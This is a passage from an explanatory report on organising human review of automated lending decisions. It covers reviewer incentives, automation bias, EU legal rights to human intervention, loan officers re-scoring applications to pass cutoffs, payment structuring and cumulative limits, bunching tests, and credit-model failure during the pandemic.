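In both studies, results improved when someone paid to make loans no longer made the final decision. The underwriters in the car experiment resemble Berg's loan officers much more than Berg's risk managers. Their poor results on difficult loans are therefore quite good evidence against sending such loans to sales staff, but weak evidence against sending them to an independent reviewer.

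Much psychological research has found that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than experts, and the car experiment's results fit this pattern. Berg considered this possibility and rejected it for the mortgage bank. The table of default rates supports Berg in a rough test of whether the bank could have done as well by refusing more applications on the rating alone. Before May 2009, the groups with ratings of 6, 7 and 8 all defaulted at between 14% and 17.5%, so if the bank had refused everyone with a rating of 8, the remaining loans would still have defaulted at 14% or more. The risk managers must have used something that the rating missed, or changed what the loan officers submitted.

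The bank in Berg's study used a coarse rating from 2008, so a better model might have captured some of what manual review added. A modern lender might start with a much stronger score, leaving less for a reviewer to add.

Neither study tested the arrangement that many lenders now want, in which a good model decides most cases and an independent, salaried person reviews the rest. A 2020 study by Costello and colleagues, cited in Jansen and colleagues' slides, comes closer. It found that human discretion improved a little on a machine's recommendations. A lender shouldn't expect its reviewers to halve defaults, but they may still help, depending largely on how it organises their work.

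### The reviewer's pay and independence

Suppose an analyst who earns a 1% commission on each approved loan reviews the request for €8,000, and the applicant has a 12% chance of default. With the earlier margin of 4% and a loss of 60% after a default, the lender would lose an average of €294 by approving it. The analyst would receive €80, usually long before the borrower stops paying.

*Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards*, by Agarwal and Ben-David, studied a bank that started paying loan officers in this way. Defaults rose by 28%. The officers also used their discretion more often, but their risk assessments did little to predict who would default. Giving people more discretion doesn't help if their pay rewards one decision over the other.

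A fixed salary removes the incentive a commission gives analysts to approve bad loans, but it creates a smaller incentive to reject good ones. If the chance of default is 2%, the lender can expect to earn €218 on the same loan. A salaried analyst gets none of that and may be blamed if the loan goes bad, but isn't blamed when a good customer is rejected and goes elsewhere. Berg's bank treated excessive defaults as a failure of risk management, but there was also an implicit understanding that risk managers would approve a certain share of applications. Some such pressure seems necessary, though a rigid target would force analysts to approve bad loans in months with too few good applications.

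Reviewers' independence also depends on whom they talk to. Berg's risk managers worked in a single city and never spoke to borrowers, but each branch always dealt with the same risk manager. This let the risk manager learn which loan officers' remarks to trust, but it could also make a familiar colleague harder to refuse. Berg cites research showing that loan officers hesitate to report bad news about borrowers they have handled before, and that rotating the officers helps. A lender might rotate reviewers for the same reason, though some of their knowledge of the loan officers would be lost.

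Berg found the same benefit from a risk manager's review whether the loan officer had handled many applications in the past year or few, so experience didn't substitute for a second person. The benefit was also no larger for existing customers, where one might expect loan officers to be too lenient. Berg concludes that it came from the opposing incentives of loan officers and risk managers. The test is indirect, because the risk managers may simply have been better at the job than any loan officer.

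### What the reviewer sees

An analyst who receives only the fields that the model used can improve on its decision only by calculating better than the model, which the car experiment suggests is unlikely. Berg's risk managers received electronic copies of every document, including the income statement and the home valuation, and could phone the loan officer. Four of their decisions show how they used this additional information.

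- A couple of 45 wanted to buy an old house. They had no savings to put in and two expensive car loans. The house clearly needed work that nobody had budgeted for, and the risk manager refused.
- An applicant owned a flat and let it out. The loan officer had entered the rent twice, under two headings, and had included the tenant's heating and utilities. On the corrected income the applicant couldn't safely afford the loan, and the risk manager refused.
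- A 33-year-old IT specialist who had lived in Europe for 18 months wanted €300,000, with payments of 60% of her net income. She had €100,000 saved, a permanent visa that didn't tie her to one employer, and a loan short enough to extend if she ran into trouble. The risk manager approved.
- A couple of 30 on temporary contracts wanted €500,000 and had no savings to put in. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent degrees and internships, and approved.

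The doubled rent would have passed every input check described earlier, because both values were plausible and consistent with each other. A person reading the lease could find the doubling in a minute. The IT specialist is the opposite case, in which a bad ratio looks much better once the reviewer knows the circumstances.

These examples may explain part of the disagreement over hard cases. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argue that lending needs human judgement most when a case is ambiguous. That is plausible when someone can check the unclear facts, such as whether two entries describe the same rent. A person has less to add when the facts are clear and only the future is uncertain. A lender should therefore prefer to refer cases where documents could resolve conflicting information, and should give the analyst those documents and permission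 to ask for more.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, seen in aviation and other monitoring work. People overlook problems that the system has not flagged, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. For example, a loan analyst might never open a forged payslip because no alert mentioned it, or might approve a loan because the model wrongly recommended it.

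The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from lending, but the result about effort applies to most review screens. If an analyst can approve with one click but must write three sentences to refuse, the screen favours approval. Asking for one sentence for either decision would be fairer.

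Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The Commission says there were 1,411 participants, all from human resources or banking. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

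If each decision had two possible answers, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, so this doesn't show blind obedience. *Fair decision making*, an earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), reports that participants largely ignored the advice, in line with their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable. Worryingly, participants rejected bad advice no more often than good advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

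A lender can work out what deference costs. Suppose an analyst simply copies the model's approval in a share *h* of the referred cases and reviews the others properly. The analyst then catches fewer bad loans and refuses fewer good ones, and both *d* and *f* shrink by the factor 1 − *h*. If each review still costs the same,

break-even amount with deference = break-even amount / (1 − *h*)

For a loan with a 2% risk, the earlier threshold was €9,900. If the analyst copies the model half the time, the threshold rises to €19,800. If the analyst always copies it (*h* = 100%), no loan is worth reviewing, whatever its size.

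The effect of trusting the model too much also depends on what it recommends. At Berg's bank, a yellow light meant that the software had rated the case as risky, so a risk manager who trusted it too much would have been too careful. An amount threshold also refers loans that the model recommends approving. If the €8,000 application reaches an analyst with a predicted default risk of 4% and the word "approve" beside it, an analyst who trusts the software too much will approve the loan even when the model is badly wrong, which is the kind of case the threshold is meant to catch.

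One remedy is to hide the model's score at first. The analyst sees the documents and the reason for the referral, such as an income that doesn't match the bank account, and records a provisional decision. The software then shows the score, and the analyst may change the decision but must note why. This lets the analyst use the score without starting from it. The process takes longer, and neither Berg nor Jansen and colleagues tested it, so a lender should try it on part of the caseload before adopting it everywhere.

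Training can help if it covers the model's actual mistakes. The safety report suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs. An analyst who has seen ten loans the model wrongly approved will probably review the next approval more carefully than one who has only heard that the model is 95% accurate.

### Time and the power to refuse

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions that people may copy a computer's decision because they lack time, context or skills, and adds that following the computer can be a way to avoid responsibility. An analyst who departs from the model and is wrong has to explain the mistake, whereas one who agreed with the model can blame it. Managers can reduce this difference by asking for the same explanation after a bad approval whether or not the software had recommended it.

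Berg's risk managers usually decided within one or two days of first hearing about a case, which gave them time to request a CV or query an entry. That is slow for a €500 purchase but reasonable for a mortgage. Where a backlog forces analysts to hurry, *d* falls, as the earlier calculation with 26-minute reviews assumed. A daily target for closed cases can do similar harm even without a backlog. If an approval takes 10 minutes and a well-documented refusal takes 40, the target gives analysts an incentive to approve, much as a commission on approvals would.

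The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the loan. At the bank Berg studied, a yellow application could not go ahead without the risk manager, even if the branch supported it. An analyst who can only comment, or whose refusals the sales manager routinely reverses, has much less influence. Loan officers will notice this and lose the discipline that comes from expecting a serious challenge. Any appeals should go to someone who doesn't earn anything from the loan.

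Berg's evidence covers only half of this authority. The risk managers could refuse loans that a loan officer wanted to make, but the bank never sent them the red applications, so the study doesn't show whether they could have identified good borrowers whom the software had refused. According to the earlier calculation, approving such borrowers is the only way review can pay when the chance of default is above 6.25%. It is also what refused applicants want from a reviewer, and EU law is most relevant to these cases.

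### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, which can include a refusal of credit. A lender may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, as a commentary on *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains.

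That case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

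The judgment makes it risky to rely on a nominal reviewer. If an analyst signs whatever the score implies, the score has in effect decided the case, and Article 22 may still apply. A lender that wants to show that a person decided will need evidence, such as cases in which analysts departed from the score and their reasons. Organising review in the way that catches bad loans also produces this evidence.

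A newer law, the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers more specific rights and has applied since 20 November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), it covers loans of up to €100,000 and drops the old €200 minimum, so it also covers many small instalment purchases. It does not cover mortgages, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026).

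Under the directive, the right to human intervention arises whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves automated processing", in the European Parliament's summary. This is broader than the GDPR's "solely". If the software scores the €8,000 application and an analyst then refuses it, the applicant can still use the right. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, divides it into three safeguards:

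- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment
- the chance to express a point of view
- a review of the assessment and of its outcome

The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The lender must also tell customers that they have these rights, according to *Consumer Credit Directive II* (Schmiedinger, 2024). Customers have a right to a review, but the reviewer may refuse the loan again.

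A customer's right to request a manual review creates referrals that no amount threshold would produce. Suppose a shop's customer applies to pay for a €300 phone in instalments, and the software rejects the application. At a margin of 4%, the lender would earn €12 if the customer repaid, so a €40 review would cost more than the loan could earn. The customer is still entitled to one. If a lender automatically refuses 200 people a day and one in ten asks for a review, its analysts need 10 more hours a day at 30 minutes a case. The lender should reserve those hours in advance, in addition to the time needed for cases referred by its own checks and thresholds.

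The reviewer of a refused loan also needs new information, because running the same record through the same model will give the same answer. The customer may be able to provide it, for example by explaining that a missed payment was a bank's mistake. The reviewer must have the power to correct the record and approve the loan.

National law can change what a reviewer must establish before approving a loan. In Germany, a bank could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan unless it had serious doubts about repayment. Under the law that implements the directive, the bank may lend only if the borrower will probably repay as agreed, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). An analyst there can no longer approve a loan just because the file gives no serious reason to doubt repayment.

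The EU's AI Act will add requirements for the systems themselves, because it classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national supervision as reasons for easing the burden on companies. The new date does not depend on when the standards appear, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

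Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Better together*, an article on fairness and oversight, explains that overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Lenders that use such a system will have to ensure that its overseers are competent. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment left this duty in place.

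A credit model in service before 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders revise their models often, so many models will probably come under the rules eventually, though it may not always be clear whether a particular revision is significant enough. The postponement doesn't affect borrowers' rights under the GDPR or the consumer credit directive, so a customer whom the software refuses today can already ask for a person to review the decision.

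## Applications and payments adjusted to avoid review

Manual review helps only with cases that reach an analyst, and the people who submit cases can influence which ones do. If a borrower who wants €5,400 knows that loans above €5,000 go to an analyst, they may ask for €5,000 and get the money the same day. A loan officer who earns a fee on each loan may be tempted to revise a debt figure that causes a refusal. Someone moving stolen money has reason to split it into several small payments.

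Adjusted records pass the input checks because the amounts are within range, the debts are plausible and each payment is below the cap. Evidence of an adjustment is usually outside the record, in earlier versions, other records from the same person, or an unusual number of cases just below the threshold.

Some adjustments do no harm. A borrower who takes €5,000 instead of €5,400 to avoid review has reduced the lender's possible loss, which is the threshold's purpose. Adjustments are a problem when they change the record without reducing the risk, as when an applicant omits a debt they still owe or borrows the remaining money through a second application.

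### Repeated scoring attempts at a European bank

The best evidence comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Like Berg's mortgage study, it used a record of changed inputs, but at this bank no risk manager reviewed applications before approval.

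A loan officer entered the applicant's data, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It refused any application rated worse than a fixed cutoff. The officer could not override a refusal but could change a figure and ask for a new rating. The 5,634 officers made 442,255 scoring attempts, an average of 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk management system kept every attempt, but the officers generally didn't know this and the bank rarely used it.

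Officers received a salary and a bonus of up to 25% of that salary. The bonus depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one step, so officers gained mainly from getting applications past the cutoff.

In January 2009 the bank moved the cutoff from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, grouped by the first rating the application received.

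| First rating | Attempts while the cutoff was 14 | Attempts while the cutoff was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumps at the first failing rating, and the jump moved when the cutoff did. Honest corrections of typing errors would not explain this, since such errors should not cluster around 15 in December and 12 in January. After allowing for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found about 30% more attempts when the first attempt failed. Officers also made more attempts for larger loans and after a few months of poor sales.

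About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt. That is roughly 5,600 applications. One of them, for a loan of €4,000 on 4 May 2009, went through five versions in 13 minutes:

| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer withdrew it |
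| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

Any of these versions would look ordinary on its own, and the bank's official systems showed only the fifth.

### How far extra attempts predict default

If officers were only correcting mistakes, loans that took many attempts should default no more often than others with the same final rating. The figures below count defaults within 12 months.

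| Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12, when the cutoff was 14 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 14, when the cutoff was 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 9, when the cutoff was 11 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 11, when the cutoff was 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The difference is large only at the cutoff, where changing a figure could turn a refusal into a loan. Across all loans, an increase from one attempt to 2.63 raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.5%.

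Loans defaulted more often when the officer had reduced the applicant's debts or living costs, but raising income or assets had no clear effect. Berg and colleagues suggest this is because officers needed documents to add income but could simply leave out a debt. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had made several attempts in quick succession. The most useful finding for a lender is that the first rating predicted default, while the improvement between the first and last ratings did not.

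Extra attempts are still a weak signal about any single borrower. Even at the cutoff, roughly nine in ten loans that took more than two attempts had not defaulted after a year, so extra attempts justify a closer look but not an automatic refusal.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the volume-based incentives still reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also finds that officers with weak sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

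### Logging attempts and routing on the first values

A lender can use this evidence by keeping every version of an application, with the time and the name of whoever entered it. The gate then calculates one decision from the first values and another from the final values. If the final decision is more favourable, the case goes to an analyst, who sees both versions and asks for proof of whatever changed.

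This rule would have referred the €4,000 loan, since its first rating was 12 and its last was 11. It would not have referred the applicant who typed a yearly income of €31,200 and corrected it to €2,600, because that correction made the application weaker. The log should group entries by applicant, so that an abandoned application and a new one a day later count as two versions of the same request.

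The workload would be less than one full-time job at the bank in the study, which has more than 1,000 branches. There, 5,600 referrals over 26 months come to about 215 a month, which would take about 108 hours a month at 30 minutes each.

The rule will probably work less well once staff know about it. The officers in the study had no reason to adjust the first values they entered, because they thought nobody would see them. If those values determine whether an application goes to manual review, some officers will adjust the figures before entering them. The lender then has to rely more on data that officers can't edit. At the bank in the study, the credit bureau score and the scores for the customer's past accounts and loans hardly changed between the first and last attempts, while the score based on income, costs, assets and debts improved.

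Sending more cases to a second person does not stop people from adjusting applications. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that internal control in small business lending led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings. A reviewer who sees only the proposed rating starts from the inflated figure.

The lender can also change the incentive. When the bank in *Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards* began paying loan officers by volume, they made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and defaults rose. Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank needs either incentives that don't reward manipulation or reliable ways to detect it. Reducing the bonus when loans default would help remove the reward for manipulation, and checking a random sample of approved cases would help detect it.

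### Large sums split into small ones

A person can also stay below a threshold by dividing one sum into several, without changing any fact. Anti-money-laundering law has dealt with this for decades. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects such reports. Some customers split their deposits to avoid the report, a practice called structuring.

One legal response to split payments is to add them together. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the US federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Deposits at different branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), businesses that receive cash must add up related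 payments over 12 months.

The other response is to make the practice a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The money can be legal, because the crime depends on the person's purpose. According to FinCEN (2025), the offence covers transactions of any amount, at any number of institutions and on any number of days, if the aim is to avoid the report.

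A lender or payment firm can catch split amounts by adding up the parts, but it has to know whose they are. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant store manager at TD Bank in New York, processed about 1,680 bank checks worth more than $92 million for a money laundering network. Nearly all were funded by cash deposits above $10,000, so the bank did have to file reports. But Aquino never named the network's leader as the person making the deposits, according to Townhall's *Former TD Bank Employee Sentenced to 46 Months* (2026). A total for the leader would therefore have been far too low. A firm can reduce this risk by taking the identity from a scanned document instead of an employee's entry. It can also keep a total for each employee, which might have revealed how many of these checks Aquino processed.

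### How a cumulative limit works

To apply a cumulative limit, the gate keeps a rolling total for each customer, each recipient and each group of linked accounts. For a new payment, the gate calculates

total = payments over the past seven days + the new payment

and refers the payment if the total exceeds the limit. Suppose a firm has a cap of €2,000 per payment and a weekly limit of €5,000, and a customer submits five payments of €1,900.

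| Day | Payment | Within the €2,000 cap? | Seven-day total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1,900 | Yes | €1,900 | Paid |
| Tuesday | €1,900 | Yes | €3,800 | Paid |
| Wednesday | €1,900 | Yes | €5,700 | Referred |
| Thursday | €1,900 | Yes | €7,600 | Referred |
| Friday | €1,900 | Yes | €9,500 | Referred |

With the cap alone, €9,500 would leave the account automatically. The weekly limit reduces this to €3,800. The weekly total includes payments waiting for review, since an analyst may still release them. If the analyst refuses a payment, the gate subtracts it from the total.

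A rolling total is safer than one that resets every Monday, because a reset could let almost €10,000 through between Sunday evening and Monday morning. The program also needs to update the total and approve the payment in a single step. If two payments arrive in the same second on Tuesday, and the program reads the total of €1,900 for both before adding either, it will approve both even though together they exceed the limit.

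A weekly limit of €5,000 still allows about €260,000 a year, so a firm may want a monthly or yearly limit as well.

The total per recipient detects large sums that arrive as smaller payments from several customers. If five customers each send €1,900 to the same new account, none of them comes near €5,000, but the recipient's total is €9,500. Landlords and shops routinely reach such totals, so the firm needs a higher limit for established recipients.

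Linking accounts is harder, because although two accounts with the same legal owner clearly belong together, two that share a phone may belong to a married couple. *Consultation Paper on Criteria and Thresholds* (2026), from the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), proposes criteria for deciding which transactions are linked. AMLA says that identifying linked transactions prevents criminals from avoiding the thresholds for customer checks by splitting their transactions. The banks that replied through the Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL (2026), objected that firms don't always have the necessary information. GDF (2026), a trade body for digital finance, argued that an IP address, device or location should not link transactions by itself. That seems right for a payment gate too, where a shared device could count as a link only when something else also matches, such as the recipient.

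Lenders need a cumulative limit as much as payment firms do. At a 4% chance of default, the break-even amount calculated earlier was €3,970, so the software could approve a €3,900 loan without manual review. If the same borrower gets a second €3,900 loan a week later, the lender has €7,800 at risk and no analyst has reviewed either loan. The amount *A* in the break-even formula should therefore be the total the customer would owe, including the new loan.

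### A test for bunching

A lender can count the loans near the threshold to find out whether people are adjusting amounts to avoid review. Without a threshold, the number of loans usually changes gradually with the amount. If people are avoiding review, more loans than expected fall just below the threshold and fewer just above it, a pattern statisticians call bunching.

The figures below are invented and describe a lender with a €5,000 threshold. The prediction is a straight line through the two lowest bands, the two highest bands and the band from €4,001 to €4,500. The calculation must exclude the three bands around the threshold because the bunching would distort the line.

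| Amount | Predicted loans per month | Actual loans per month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,001–3,500 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| €3,501–4,000 | 380 | 380 | 0 |
| €4,001–4,500 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| €4,501–5,000 | 340 | 520 | +180 |
| €5,001–5,500 | 320 | 210 | −110 |
| €5,501–6,000 | 300 | 250 | −50 |
| €6,001–6,500 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| €6,501–7,000 | 260 | 260 | 0 |

A count of 340 would typically vary by about its square root, or 18, so an excess of 180 is too large to be due to chance. The threshold also has 160 fewer loans above it than expected, which suggests that most of the excess loans would otherwise have been larger.

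The lender can then estimate whether these loans are worse than others. Suppose that 3% of loans normally default at this size, but 4.5% of the 520 do. If the 340 expected loans default at the normal rate, the rate among the other 180 is

(520 × 4.5% − 340 × 3%) / 180 ≈ 7.3%

A rate near 3% would instead suggest that borrowers are simply asking for a little less, and the lender could leave them alone.

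A cluster can have several innocent causes:

- people like round numbers, and €5,000 is one
- a popular product costs €4,990
- the lender advertises loans of "up to €5,000"
- a shop's insurance covers only a certain amount of cash, so it goes to the bank before it reaches that sum
- customers want to avoid a delay and have nothing to hide

To separate these causes, the lender can look at the same amounts before the threshold existed, or change the threshold and see whether the cluster moves. A cluster caused by round numbers stays at €5,000 when the threshold changes. The lender can also test the first and final values separately. If a cluster appears only in the final values, someone created it by editing. Berg and colleagues tested the first ratings at the bank they studied and found no jump in the number of applications at the cutoff, though the test was not very precise.

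The test applies to the group and cannot identify individuals. In the example, about two thirds of the loans just below €5,000 would have been there anyway. Similarly, FinCEN doesn't require a bank to report a customer as suspicious for making cash deposits close to $10,000, unless the bank has some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the report required above that amount.

The US tax agency, the IRS, seized money from people because their deposits looked structured. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the owners had obtained the money legally in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where its source could be determined. Most of them ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations, according to Techdirt's *Investigation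 Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that 231 cases involved no tax violation either, and that the owners in those cases lost $17.3 million. Some of them may have broken the law against structuring, but an automated check that froze accounts on the same evidence would mostly affect honest customers.

### Published, secret and random thresholds

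Publishing a review threshold is fair in the sense that everyone knows when to expect a delay, but it also lets people avoid review by keeping amounts just below it. If the threshold is lowered, they can do the same at the new amount. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order requiring money transfer and currency exchange businesses in some areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. It also encouraged them to report transactions that seem designed to stay below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

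Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, mostly against people who apply once. Anyone who submits many cases will notice which ones go to review, and employees may already know the rule. Secrecy also hurts honest customers, who can't plan around a delay or understand why it happened. In the EU, borrowers' right to an explanation limits how much a lender can hide.

Random review does not depend on a secret. If the gate refers each case below the threshold with probability *q*, the chance that an analyst sees at least one of *n* cases is

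1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* = 10%, a borrower who adjusts a single application has a 90% chance of avoiding review. A loan officer who adjusts 20 applications has only a 12% chance of avoiding review on all of them. Random review is therefore much better at deterring staff than customers, provided that discovery has consequences.

Random review also sends good cases to analysts, so the lender should concentrate it where adjustment is likely. In the example, reviewing 10% of the 880 loans between €4,001 and €5,000 adds 88 cases a month, or 44 hours of review. A stronger version draws a separate random threshold between €4,000 and €5,000 for each case. A request for €4,900 then has a 90% chance of review, so borrowers gain very little by staying just below €5,000. But if borrowers didn't change their behaviour, this version would add about 480 referrals a month, most of them needless.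 In both versions, the program must store the result of the draw, or people could resubmit the same application until they avoided review.

Thresholds can also depend on how well the firm knows the customer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the Treasury was working on higher reporting thresholds based on how long a bank has known its client, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Such thresholds would spare many honest customers from being reported, but they would also make an old account more valuable to anyone who takes it over.

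A published maximum combined with random review below it seems the best arrangement for most lenders. The maximum and the cumulative limit should apply without exception, so that they limit losses even when someone knows every rule. The lender can tell staff and customers that it keeps every version of an application and reviews some at random, because the warning helps deter manipulation. It has less reason to publish the number of attempts or the size of a change in stated debts that will trigger a referral.

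## Valid inputs on which the model is wrong

In the previous section, bad applications passed the gate because someone had adjusted them. A bad loan can also pass when every figure in the application is correct and nobody has tried to avoid review. In that case, the model's assessment of the figures is wrong.

### Well formed, true and familiar

A record should meet three separate conditions before a lender relies on the model's estimate. It should have the right fields, types and ranges, its values should accurately describe the real applicant, and it should resemble the cases the model was trained on.

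The applicant with a monthly income of €2,600 asks for €3,000 over 24 months, a loan that the software may approve alone. Schema validation tests only whether the record is well formed, so it would accept an income of €2,600 from anyone. The comparison with salary payments partly tests whether the record is true, since it confirms what the employer paid in the past three months, but it can't reveal a debt to a relative. Neither check tests whether the record resembles those the model learned from. If the applicant moved to the country last year and the model learned only from long-term residents, the model will still return a probability such as 4%, in the same format as for everyone else.

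| Applicant | Well formed | True | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an income of "two thousand" | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| States €2,600 but earns €1,700 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earns €2,600 and arrived last year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earns €2,600 at a hotel in February 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hotel worker's record has all three properties, but the model can still be badly wrong. The lender may have lent to thousands of similar people who repaid, but the hotels closed a month later. New applications look the same as before, but similar applicants are now more likely to default.

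Distribution shift covers two problems, a change in who applies and a change in what their data imply. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a way to separate them when a credit model starts to perform worse. The method first tests whether a different mix of applicants explains the decline, then whether changes in their data do, and attributes the rest to the model. It requires repayment records, so the lender learns the cause only after making the loans.

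### Car loans before and after March 2020

Khoei used the pandemic to measure what happens when that connection changes. Lenders automate the safer applications, so simply comparing automated and manual car loans would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked at the credit scores at which Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance arms switch many applications from people to software. At Nissan, a borrower with a score of 722 is more likely to get an automated decision than a nearly identical borrower with a score of 718.

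The sample is 179,968 new-car loans to borrowers within 20 points of such a cutoff. Income and the presence of a co-borrower did not jump at the cutoffs, and before the pandemic neither did loan terms, so a jump in defaults should come from how the lender made the decision. Khoei measured the difference between automated and manual loans before and after the pandemic began, and subtracted the earlier difference from the later one.

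| Default within | Automated minus manual, before the pandemic | Change after it began | Average default rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points (not significant) | +3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 0.5 points (not significant) | +9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 1.6 points (not significant) | +14.3 points | 2.7% |

Software and people did about equally well in normal times, but software did worse afterwards. The 12-month result is the weakest because it is significant only at the 10% level.

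The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Software handled about a third of the loans in the sample. Even if every default had been among them, only about 1% of the automated loans would have defaulted within 12 months, so a rise of 3.6 percentage points can't apply to automated loans in general. It is an estimate for the few borrowers for whom the cutoff determined whether software handled the loan. In the pooled data, crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points. The method therefore scales up a small difference in defaults, along with any error in it. The 36-month estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

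The cutoffs are also at fairly high credit scores, so they provide little evidence about riskier borrowers. Khoei made a broader comparison, across 4.45 million loans, between fully automated lenders and lenders that also use people. Defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to those at the mixed lenders, by 1.2 points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. The 12-month rise was 2.6 points larger among borrowers with below-median credit scores.

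These figures are more plausible, but they are relative. Khoei's averages imply that the 12-month default rate across all the lenders fell from roughly 1.9% before the pandemic to 0.5% afterwards, during a period of stimulus payments and postponed debts. Mixed lenders started at 2.5% and fully automated ones at 0.4%, so the mixed lenders' default rate could fall much further. Their underwriters may have contributed to the drop, but the difference in customers could also explain some of it.

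### What the underwriters did differently

After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger than manual ones, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Khoei argues that the software's lending decisions did not change, while underwriters approved smaller loans because they could see that postponed debts were inflating credit scores and could expect layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. This is a reasonable inference, but the data include only the terms of each loan, not the underwriter's reasons. The estimates are also imprecise, and the estimate that the gap in loan size widened by 57% of the car's value is hard to believe. Khoei also mentions longer repayment periods on automated loans, but that difference was not statistically significant.

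Interest rates on automated loans rose by about 3 points relative to manual ones. Khoei suggests that the lenders knew their models had become less reliable and charged for the risk. The higher payments may have caused some defaults.

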